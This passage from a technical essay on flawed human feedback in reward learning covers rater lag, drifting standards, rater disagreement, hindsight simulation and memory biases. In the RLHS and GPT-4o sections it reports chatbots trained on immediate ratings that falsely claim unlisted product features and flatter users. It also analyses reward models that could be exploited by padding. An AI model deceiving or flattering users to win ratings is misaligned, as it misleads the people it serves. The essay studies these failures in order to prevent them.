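Clustered errors can even be harmless. A small vision-language model labelled pairs of images for CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole, and got 46% of them wrong. The agent still reached a return of −201, while an agent trained with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs where the pole stood at nearly the same angle in both images, so a wrong label made little difference. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of the damage unless the developer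 also knows which pairs are mislabelled.

An attacker may deliberately flip some preference labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) defend against this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* by removing or down-weighting the pairs whose reversal would change training most, without trying to identify which pairs the attacker altered.

### How timing errors turn into wrong labels

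A rater who never makes a mistake can still produce wrong labels if her ratings arrive late. Suppose she labels a robot's segments good or bad, and 20% of her labels land in the next segment, as happens with a one-second lag and five-second segments. A misplaced label does no harm if the next segment deserves the same one. If neighbouring segments deserve opposite labels 40% of the time, the share of wrong labels is

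$$0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.08$$

In this example, 20% of the labels are wrong where the behaviour changes, and none are wrong where it stays the same. A developer who compared the labels with careful ratings of the same segments would find an overall flip rate of 8% and might use that figure in the corrected loss. Where the behaviour changes, this correction raises the fitted probability of the right label only from 0.80 to 0.86. Everywhere else, it exaggerates the scores.

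Late labels do more damage when people comment on mistakes more often than on good behaviour. Suppose a robot drops a box 100 times and picks it up in the following segment each time. The rater complains about every drop but praises only 20 of the recoveries. If one label in five arrives a segment late, 20 complaints are attached to recoveries, along with 16 of the 20 pieces of praise. Of these 36 labels, 56% are wrong, so the reward model learns that picking up the box is bad. If labels were instead flipped at random with a probability below one half, recoveries would still have more praise than complaints, though by a smaller margin.

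The time of each press can help correct these errors. If the lag is constant, shifting every label back by that amount removes them. If the lag varies, the developer could estimate each label's flip probability from the time since the segment began, as FA-DPO does from the length of an answer. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Rajaram and colleagues tested their methods on such errors, so shifting the labels first is the safer choice.

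## Raters who change their standards and disagree with each other

Two ratings of the same behaviour can conflict even if both arrive on time and neither was given by mistake. A trainer may expect more in the tenth minute than in the first, and two raters may want different things.

### Praise early, blame later

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested whether people judge a step by itself or against what they have come to expect. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

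The dog followed a script and ignored the ratings. In the third and last episode, it always took a safe detour. Its earlier behaviour differed between three groups of participants.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating for the first step of the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

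People who had seen worse behavior praised the step, while the others punished it. If an agent improves, its trainer sees better behavior over time, so her standard rises and she begins to punish steps she would once have praised. Earlier studies also found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but those trainers may have been tired.

However, the ratings were only partly relative. A dog that takes the same detour three times gets neither better nor worse, so a purely relative rating would be zero, but these dogs got the lowest average rating. The participants had seen examples of the best route, so they presumably compared the dog with that too.

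### Regression on drifting scores

Suppose a robot can cross a room by bumping along the furniture, by taking a detour or by going straight. These are worth 0, 6 and 10 points to its owner. She rates each crossing by how much better or worse it was than the robot's usual one, and she never makes a mistake.

| The robot's usual crossing | Ratings for bumping | Ratings for the detour | Ratings for going straight |
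|---|---|---|---|
| Bumping | 80 ratings of 0 | 20 ratings of +6 | None |
| Detour | None | 80 ratings of 0 | 20 ratings of +4 |
| Straight | None | 5 ratings of −4 | 95 ratings of 0 |
| **Average** | **0** | **0.95** | **0.70** |

Regression predicts the average rating for each kind of crossing, so the reward model ranks the detour above the straight route. The straight route has a lower average because the robot mastered it last, when the owner's standard was highest. A policy trained on this model would go back to taking detours. If the robot keeps going straight 95% of the time, the owner has to give about 500 ratings in the last stage, instead of 100, before the averages rank the two routes correctly.

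The ratings do contain the right order of the two routes, because whenever the owner rated both against the same standard, she gave the straight one 4 points more.

### COACH treats a rating as a comparison with the current policy

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that the dog study introduced in 2017, assumes that people rate as this owner does. It interprets a rating as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action:

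$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the policy would choose. In the example, the detour's advantage is +6 while the robot usually bumps into things and −4 once it usually goes straight. When the policy always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, which would explain why trainers praise less over time.

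COACH applies the rating $f$ directly to the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The GRPO update for language models has the same form, but there the software calculates the advantage. COACH relies on the trainer to have made the comparison in her head. If her ratings equal the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change to it would help.

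A rating of zero leaves the policy unchanged, and any praise makes the praised action more likely. TAMER, by contrast, treats each rating as a target for its prediction, so praise weaker than it predicted can make the praised action less likely. The researchers demonstrated this by training a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with many quick rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward, because the reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted and lowered the prediction for staying below the one for driving.

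### How COACH handles the lag

The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so COACH needed a way to credit earlier steps. It keeps an *eligibility trace* $e$, a running total of the changes that would make recent actions more likely. Older actions count for less:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The trace leaves out the latest $d$ steps, which are too recent to have caused the rating, and the factor $\lambda$ sets how quickly the trace fades. The researchers used $d = 6$, or 0.2 seconds, and $\lambda = 0.95$ for ordinary ratings of +1 and −1. With these values, the trace loses half its weight every 0.45 seconds, and 62% of the weight falls between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the press, the range they give for human delay. The trace is in effect an assumed delay distribution that peaks at the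 shortest possible lag.

A separate button gave a reward of +4 and used $\lambda = 0.9999$. With this value, the trace keeps about 70% of its weight after two minutes, so one press rewards nearly everything the robot has done in that time. The trainer, one of the researchers, used this button to teach the robot to drive to the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4.

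COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three that didn't require combining earlier lessons. But the only trainer was a researcher who deliberately gave the kind of feedback COACH expects. In a simulated maze, each method did best with the feedback it was designed for. When the simulated trainer rated improvement, TAMER never reached the goal in 29% of runs. When the trainer gave +1 for every correct action regardless of the policy, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The dog study suggests that people's ratings lie between these two kinds of feedback.

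### What a reusable reward model needs

COACH never builds a reward model, so the robot stops learning when the trainer leaves. A developer who wants a model that can also train a second robot can't get one by fitting the same ratings, because the same rating can describe different behavior. A zero may mean that a beginner bumped into the furniture as usual or that an expert went straight as usual. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, calls such feedback mathematically distinct from a reward.

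To make the ratings comparable, the developer has to add back the standard that the trainer subtracted. One way is to store the policy version with each rating and give it to the reward model as an input. Another is to have raters rescore a few old clips at regular intervals. If the average score for those clips falls from 4.0 to 3.4, the developer can add 0.6 to the new ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists drift among the common errors in preference data for language models and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Asking people to compare two recorded clips avoids much of the problem, because they judge both at the same time.

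Sometimes a person's wishes really change, and the developer should follow the change instead of removing it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a user whose preferences switch up to $K$ times. An agent that never uses feedback on its actions makes mistakes in proportion to the length of the interaction. If the agent corrects itself after its first error following each switch, its mistakes grow only in proportion to $K$, provided that the feedback identifies the right action. Asking a rater to score old clips again can help distinguish a change in her wishes from a change in her standard. If she gives all the clips lower scores but ranks them as before, her standard has risen. If she ranks them differently on repeated tests, she probably wants something else.

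### The GUIDE study

GUIDE, the system whose 50 trainers rated agents continuously by mouse position, uses those ratings to train a reward model that then replaces the trainer. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Bowling and two maze games: Find Treasure, in which the agent could see only part of the maze, and Hide and Seek, in which it had to catch an opponent.

GUIDE adds each rating to the game's own reward and trains the agent on the sum using DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Meanwhile, it trains a neural network by regression to predict the ratings from the agent's observations and actions. After ten minutes the trainer leaves, and the network supplies the ratings for another ten.

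All methods did about equally well in Bowling. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG without ratings, and it reached DDPG's level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. However, GUIDE also learned from the game's rewards, while Deep TAMER learned only from the ratings, so the comparison doesn't show which method uses ratings better. The 15 trainers who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests produced better agents than the group as a whole.

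Adding ratings to the reward can lead an agent to collect praise indefinitely instead of finishing the task. The maze games probably prevented this, because the agent lost 1 point per step and ratings ran from −1 to +1. Even the highest rating at every step would only have cancelled the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people's standards often change during training. But their network predicts ratings only from what the agent saw and did, so it averages early and late standards, as in the example of the three routes.

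### Pref-GUIDE compares ratings from the same few seconds

Ji and Chen (2025) reused the GUIDE ratings in *Pref-GUIDE* and tried to remove the drift. They first looked for pairs of very similar moments at least 100 time steps apart and found that the same person often rated them very differently. This is strong evidence of inconsistency over time, as they say, but it doesn't show that standards rose. Random ratings or a badly corrected lag would also give similar moments different scores. A clearer test would be whether the later moment usually got the lower rating.

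Their method, Pref-GUIDE Individual, turns each person's scores into comparisons:

1. Take ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds.
2. Compare every rating with every other, which gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
3. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, label the pair a tie. Otherwise label the moment with the higher rating as preferred.
4. Move the window forward by one rating and repeat.
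5. Fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to all the pairs.

Because the windows overlap, each further rating adds only nine new pairs. Ten minutes of feedback still produces about 10,800 comparisons from 1,200 ratings, though the comparisons contain no information beyond what is in the ratings.

To see why this removes drift, write $q(t)$ for the quality of the behaviour at time $t$ and $b(t)$ for the rater's standard. Her rating is $f(t) = q(t) - b(t)$, and the difference between two ratings is

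$$f(t_1) - f(t_2) = \big[q(t_1) - q(t_2)\big] - \big[b(t_1) - b(t_2)\big]$$

Suppose her standard rises steadily by 1 point, half the length of the scale, over ten minutes. Two ratings in the same window are at most 4.5 seconds apart, so the second bracket is at most 0.0075, far below the 0.1 points that count as a tie. For two ratings at opposite ends of the session, the bracket could reach 1.

Now suppose that she also responds $\ell$ seconds late, so $f(t) = q(t-\ell) - b(t)$. The difference becomes

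$$f(t_1) - f(t_2) = \big[q(t_1-\ell) - q(t_2-\ell)\big] - \big[b(t_1) - b(t_2)\big]$$

The standard still cancels, but the lag doesn't, because it matches her ratings to the wrong behaviour instead of adding the same amount to both ratings. Suppose the agent makes one mistake, in the third half-second of a five-second window, and the lag is one second. The low rating is then recorded for the fifth half-second. The labels should mark the third half-second as worse than the other nine, but they mark the fifth that way instead, so 17 of the 45 labels are wrong. The developer therefore still has to correct the lag before forming the pairs.

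The rater also has to apply the same standard at both moments. She may expect more from an agent that can see the treasure than from one that is still searching. If the treasure comes into view halfway through a window, the difference between her ratings will partly reflect the change in her standard. Short windows also rarely include both a beginner's attempt and an expert's, so the reward model has to infer how the two compare from a chain of smaller differences.

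With the 15 trainers who had the highest test scores, Pref-GUIDE Individual beat GUIDE in all three games. Performance fell when Ji and Chen removed either the windows or the ties. With all 50 trainers, Pref-GUIDE Individual did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Comparing nearby ratings removes the effect of slow changes in a trainer's standards, but not a careless trainer's moment-to-moment errors.

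### Fifty reward models vote

Pref-GUIDE Voting is meant to cancel these errors by averaging over people. Ji and Chen train a separate reward model on each of 50 people's comparisons, then use all 50 models to score every pair of moments. A model contributes 1 if it scores the first moment higher, 0 if it scores the second higher and 0.5 if the two scores are nearly equal. The average of these contributions is the pair's new label. If 30 models score the first moment higher, 10 score the second higher and 10 give nearly equal scores, the label is (30 + 5)/50 = 0.7. Ji and Chen then train a final reward model on these labels, and it guides the agent after the trainer has left.

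Voting did best overall, whether Ji and Chen evaluated it on the 15 trainers or on all 50. In both maze games, it beat DDPG with a detailed reward hand-designed by experts. Some of this advantage could come from having 50 people's data instead of one person's. To test this, Ji and Chen trained a single reward model on everyone's pooled data. It did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the two maze games. Replacing the share of votes with a plain majority label also did worse. So extra data doesn't explain the whole advantage in the mazes, where keeping raters separate and recording how far they agreed both helped.

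The 15 trainers with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the group, and their models cast between 29% and 30% of the winning votes in each game, so their models voted with the majority nearly as often as everyone else's. We would expect this if all 50 trainers wanted the same thing and differed mainly in how carefully they rated.

### When averaging removes noise

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) argues for combining raters and improves on a simple majority vote. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so following the first rater alone would be better.

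The developer can identify the reliable rater without knowing any correct answers. If both answers are equally likely to be right, she agrees with each of the other two raters on 58% of pairs, while they agree with each other on only 52%. Chhan and colleagues use the Spectral Meta-Learner, which estimates reliability from these patterns of agreement and gives more weight to reliable raters. In their tests with crowds of 7 to 15 simulated raters, it usually beat the majority vote when raters' error rates differed widely.

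The method assumes that most raters share one goal. A lone rater who wants something different agrees with nobody, so she looks unreliable and gets little weight. Several raters who share a different goal are easier to recognise because they agree with each other, unlike raters who make independent errors. Chhan and colleagues report that their method can detect such a minority, though they too tested this only on simulated raters.

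### When averaging hides a difference in values

Other researchers object to treating disagreement as error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference. The researchers then read a sample of the disputed pairs to look for the causes of disagreement, allowing for several causes per pair.

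| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

One study concluded that most disagreement between raters comes from personal taste rather than error. It also found that ordinary reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed. The researchers instead trained a model to predict a range of rewards for each answer, and it was better at identifying the pairs that divided raters.

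The analysis of causes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers inferred the raters' reasons from the texts instead of asking them. Almost any two answers differ in length, so length may not have been the reason, and none of the categories covers a rater who clicked on the wrong answer by accident.

Still, averaging across raters does harm when their preferences really differ. Suppose 60% of users always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their choices gives short answers a slightly higher reward, and a policy trained to maximise that reward may then write short answers for everyone. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore recommends keeping each rater's labels and choosing raters who reflect the intended users. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that even methods designed for diverse preferences can hide that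 diversity if their last step selects one of several acceptable answers.

Both of these works favour preserving disagreement, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that disagreement is hard to tell from error in practice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) has the same difficulty. It studied posts that people had labelled as hateful or merely offensive and found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident at the boundary between the two. With only three raters per post, a two-to-one split could mean that one rater had a different threshold or had misread the post.

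### Asking the same people again

Asking the same rater the same question twice can separate the two explanations. Suppose again that 60% of all choices favour the short answer. If the raters form two groups with firm tastes, each rater repeats her choice every time. If instead every rater is unsure and picks the short answer 60% of the time, she repeats her choice only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Two different raters agree 52% of the time in both cases, so collecting one label from each person can't distinguish them.

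Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated ratings in existing data. In one exchange, the user said hello and the chatbot offered help. The same person rated it three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests asked for the same thing in different words, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings express no settled preference, so a personalised reward model can learn nothing from them.

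Ghafouri and colleagues also dispute that such inconsistencies average out. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points higher for harm, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But strict raters may look consistent only because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself by 15 points. If so, removing inconsistent raters could remove lenient people along with careless ones. The researchers leave open whether doing so improves a reward model.

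The evidence favours averaging in games such as GUIDE's, where everyone has the same goal. For chatbot answers, a developer should first ask the same people some questions more than once and check whether those who disagree with the majority agree with one another. Even consistent disagreement may come from different interpretations of a word rather than different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both would rate consistently, so the developer would discover the difference only by asking them what they meant.

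## Rating before or after the outcome is known

A person who gets advice from an assistant on Monday can rate it differently on Friday without changing her standard, because by then she knows how it turned out. Her Monday rating is easy to match to the right answer, but if the answer's value depends on later events, she has to predict them. Her Friday rating reflects what happened, but by then she has heard other answers and made her own decisions, and she may not remember exactly what the assistant told her.

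### A claim that is true half the time

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a shopping assistant about a model whose resolution isn't listed. Half of such televisions have 8K. The assistant can claim that this one does or say that it doesn't know. Before delivery, customers rate the claim 1 and "I don't know" 0.2. After delivery, customers whose television has 8K rate the claim 1, and the rest rate it −1. Customers who heard "I don't know" have no reason to change their rating.

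| Answer | Rating in the chat | Average rating after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| "It has 8K" | 1 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The order reverses. Collecting more ratings during the chat would not reveal the problem, and neither would checks for noise and disagreement, because the customers agree with one another and would give the same answer a minute later.

If the television has 8K with probability $p$, the claim's expected rating after delivery is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. This exceeds 0.2 only when $p$ is above 0.6, so late ratings favour the claim only when it is right more than 60% of the time.

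The developer needs more of these ratings, because individual ratings of the claim now vary with a standard deviation of 1. It takes about 100 of them for the gap of 0.2 to be twice the standard error. Some customers will also mark the assistant down for a slow courier or a faulty remote control.

Knowing the outcome doesn't necessarily tell people which decision led to it. Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023), in *Credit Assignment*, had people steer through a grid towards one of four targets of different value, with up to 31 moves per round. Of the several learning models they compared with people's performance, the closest match gave every move in a round equal credit for the result. These people were learning from their own moves, not rating an assistant, but a customer disappointed with a television may have similar trouble deciding which of an assistant's ten answers to blame.

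### Simulating the outcome first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that immediate ratings do more than leave out information. They reward an assistant for making the user's forecast too optimistic. Write $s$ for the state of the world after the conversation, $z$ for the user's state of mind, and $EU(s,z)$ for the benefit she can expect from then on. Her immediate rating estimates the *foresight value*:

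$$V_{\text{fore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

where $b$ is her belief about the world. The assistant's words shape $z$, and through it $b$, so a false claim can raise this value without improving anything. The *hindsight value* replaces her belief with a distribution $P$ that doesn't depend on what the assistant said:

$$V_{\text{hind}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

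The user's state of mind still appears inside $EU$ because the conversation affects which television she buys, but it no longer affects whether that television has 8K.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and some of them would harm people. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them, in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

1. The assistant talks with a real or simulated user.
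2. The user decides what to do, such as which product to buy.
3. A language model simulates the consequences. Leaving the conversation out of its prompt keeps the assistant's claims from influencing the result.
4. The evaluator sees the consequences and then gives a rating.

They also prove a limit on the error that remains if the evaluator sees only $N$ steps of consequences. When later rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two policies by at most

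$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. After a short simulation, evaluators can therefore still favour a television that breaks in its third week. The argument also assumes that evaluators add up the rewards they have seen, with some random error, but experiments on memory suggest that people don't judge experiences this way.

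### Results with simulated customers

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers who were choosing one of three products or nothing. Each product had a price and eight features, and the chatbot's list marked some features as unspecified. The customer required a particular feature but couldn't see the features. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and picked which of two shops had served it better. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons and no human ratings.

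Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the lowest price the customer could have paid for that feature, divided by the price she paid. If two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

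The table shows results for a chatbot built on Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. Unlike PPO, DPO uses no separate reward model.

| Training | When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

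An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. They would have done better to buy nothing, yet their satisfaction was almost as high as the scale allows. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended the cheapest television and said it had 8K, although its resolution was unspecified. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the cheapest television that had 8K.

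The effect extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a set of tests of whether a model invents facts, Llama 3 8B scored an average of 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings in the shop, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### Results with people

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person saw one chatbot's answers, chose a product or declined to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

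| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have found no meaningful difference between the two chatbots.

The statistical tests overstate the precision of these results because they treat all 200 people as independent. People in the same scenario saw answers from the same pre-written set, so the comparison really covers ten scenarios, though Liang and colleagues report that the advantage was consistent across them. Nobody spent any money. What buyers learned before the second rating was also the main component of true utility, so that rating and true utility would be expected to move together.

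People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so that rating was still a forecast about the products they turned down. For example, if a chatbot falsely tells a customer that no television in the shop has 8K, she may leave satisfied and never find out.

### Dependence on the simulator

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is tolerable because its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so training doesn't reward the assistant for causing them. But an error that always goes in the same direction can still make the wrong answer score higher. In the 8K example, suppose the simulator delivers a suitable television 70% of the time instead of 50%. The claim then averages 0.4 and again scores higher than "I don't know", even though the assistant hasn't influenced the simulation.

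Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator, the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. True utility with PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. This is encouraging, but the shop is an easy case, since the outcome depends mostly on whether one product has one feature. They acknowledge that a simple query may not capture longer chains of cause and effect, such as the results of career advice.

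The simulated evaluator also needs checking. In ten scenarios with 30 people each, the language model preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But a model that agrees with the majority in 80% of all scenarios would match it in all ten about one time in nine, and the majority's choice doesn't show how many people disagreed.

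More recent papers each address part of this problem. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compares simulated users with the real conversations they are supposed to reproduce, then revises each user's description where the two differ. A similar comparison could show whether a simulator's predicted outcomes are too optimistic. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events and tells agents each day how their earlier commitments turned out. Real records avoid a simulator's errors, but they can't show what would have happened if a customer had received different advice. *HINT-SD* (2026) assigns credit by attaching after-the-fact corrections to particular turns, such as one for a missing access token at turn 14, instead of giving one verdict on the whole run.

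### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after it made the chatbot flatter users. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

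OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its longer account, dated 2 May, is more cautious. The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased the flattery further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

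The 8K example shows how a modest extra reward can do this. If the developer gives immediate ratings a weight of $w$ and late ratings a weight of $1-w$, the reward is $w$ for the claim and 0.2 for "I don't know". The claim therefore gets the higher reward whenever $w$ is above 0.2.

OpenAI's offline tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trial measured reactions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward, which also used those ratings.

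It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", and neither account reports a test in which the company removed one change at a time. OpenAI also said that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, though without evidence of a broad effect. We also don't know how much the timing of the ratings was to blame. Some users may value flattery just as much a week later, in which case asking them later would not have helped.

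### How people judge a past episode

Late ratings have their own weakness, which psychologists have studied since the early 1990s. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. After each trial, they spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire. They then had to choose which trial to repeat.

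Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman and colleagues call this a mistake, and doubt that the same students would have chosen to continue if they had been offered a dry towel after the first 60 seconds.

The milder ending seems to explain the choice. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell noticeably in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with five of the other 11. When the researchers repeated the experiment without asking for moment-by-moment reports, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

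People judge an episode largely by its most intense moment and its last (the *peak-end effect*), and its length hardly affects their judgment (*duration neglect*). In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students pleasant and unpleasant film clips, each in a short version and one about three times as long. The students rated the short pleasant clips 49.7 out of 100 for overall pleasure and the long ones 52.9.

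The effect also appears in medicine. *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) reports a trial with 682 patients in which doctors prolonged half of the procedures by briefly leaving the tip of the instrument in place at the end. The last moments hurt less, and these patients remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, rating it 4.4 on a ten-point scale against 4.9 for the other patients.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later judgements. Duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all moments predicted those judgements about as well as peak-end scores did. So the evidence that people neglect duration is stronger than the evidence that peaks and endings matter more than the rest of the experience.

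Other studies found limits to the peak-end rule. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) did not reproduce, in three experiments with 988 people, an earlier finding that adding a lesser gift to a good one makes people less satisfied. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the time-weighted average over a whole day best predicted how people later judged the day. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) found that the effects in everyday life depended on whether the question was general or specific.

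In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people looked back on a demanding mental task, which is closer to rating a chatbot than enduring cold water is. The peak, end and average of their moment-by-moment ratings each helped predict their later judgement, but the total did not.

### Fitting a sum to remembered ratings

Many reward models use the total. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which people read reports of someone else's discomfort, given every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though the longer series only adds five more minutes of discomfort.

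Suppose raters average the worst moment and the last, and count discomfort as negative. The shorter series gets −8 and the longer one −6. A reward model that gives each level of discomfort its own reward and adds them up has to satisfy

$$r_2 + r_5 + r_8 = -8, \qquad r_2 + r_5 + r_8 + r_4 = -6$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $r_4 = +2$. The model fits both ratings perfectly, but it assigns a positive reward to moderate discomfort, so a policy trained on it would add as much moderate discomfort as possible.

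| Steps at level 4 added after 2-5-8 | Total discomfort | Rater's score | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | −8 | −8 |
| 1 | 19 | −6 | −6 |
| 5 | 35 | −6 | +2 |
| 10 | 55 | −6 | +12 |

A support chatbot could exploit the same error by following a serious mistake with a long series of mildly tedious turns. Averaging the step rewards instead of adding them reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The same two ratings then give $r_4 = 0$, so moderate discomfort carries no penalty.

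A reward model with memory of earlier steps could store the worst moment so far and fit these ratings correctly. It would no longer reward endless padding, but it would still give 2-5-8-4 a higher reward than 2-5-8, because the raters prefer it. The developer has to decide whether the system should improve people's experience or their later judgement of it. Showing raters a full record may not make their judgement match the experience, since the people who preferred 2-5-8-4 could see every number.

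She can instead ask at the third step whether the person wants to continue or stop, which is the choice between cold water and a dry towel. For advice whose value becomes clear later, she can ask about a single claim once the outcome is known, such as whether the television had 8K. The answer applies to one turn of the conversation, and the customer can check it in the screen settings instead of relying on memory of the chat.

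## What the reward model learns to prefer when credit goes astray

When ratings are assigned to the wrong steps, the reward model converges to a specific score for each kind of step, which a short calculation can predict.

### Each step gets another step's reward

Suppose a trainer's rating at time $t$ is about what happened $d$ steps earlier. Write $r(x)$ for what she thinks of a step of kind $x$. Her rating is then

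$$h_t = r(x_{t-d}) + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is random error that averages zero. The developer assumes a lag of $d'$ and files the rating under step $t-d'$. Step $i$ therefore receives the rating that arrived at time $i+d'$, which was about step $i+d'-d$. Least squares predicts the average of the ratings filed under each kind of step, so with plenty of data the model's score is

$$\hat r(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x_{i-(d-d')}) \,\big|\, x_i = x\,\big]$$

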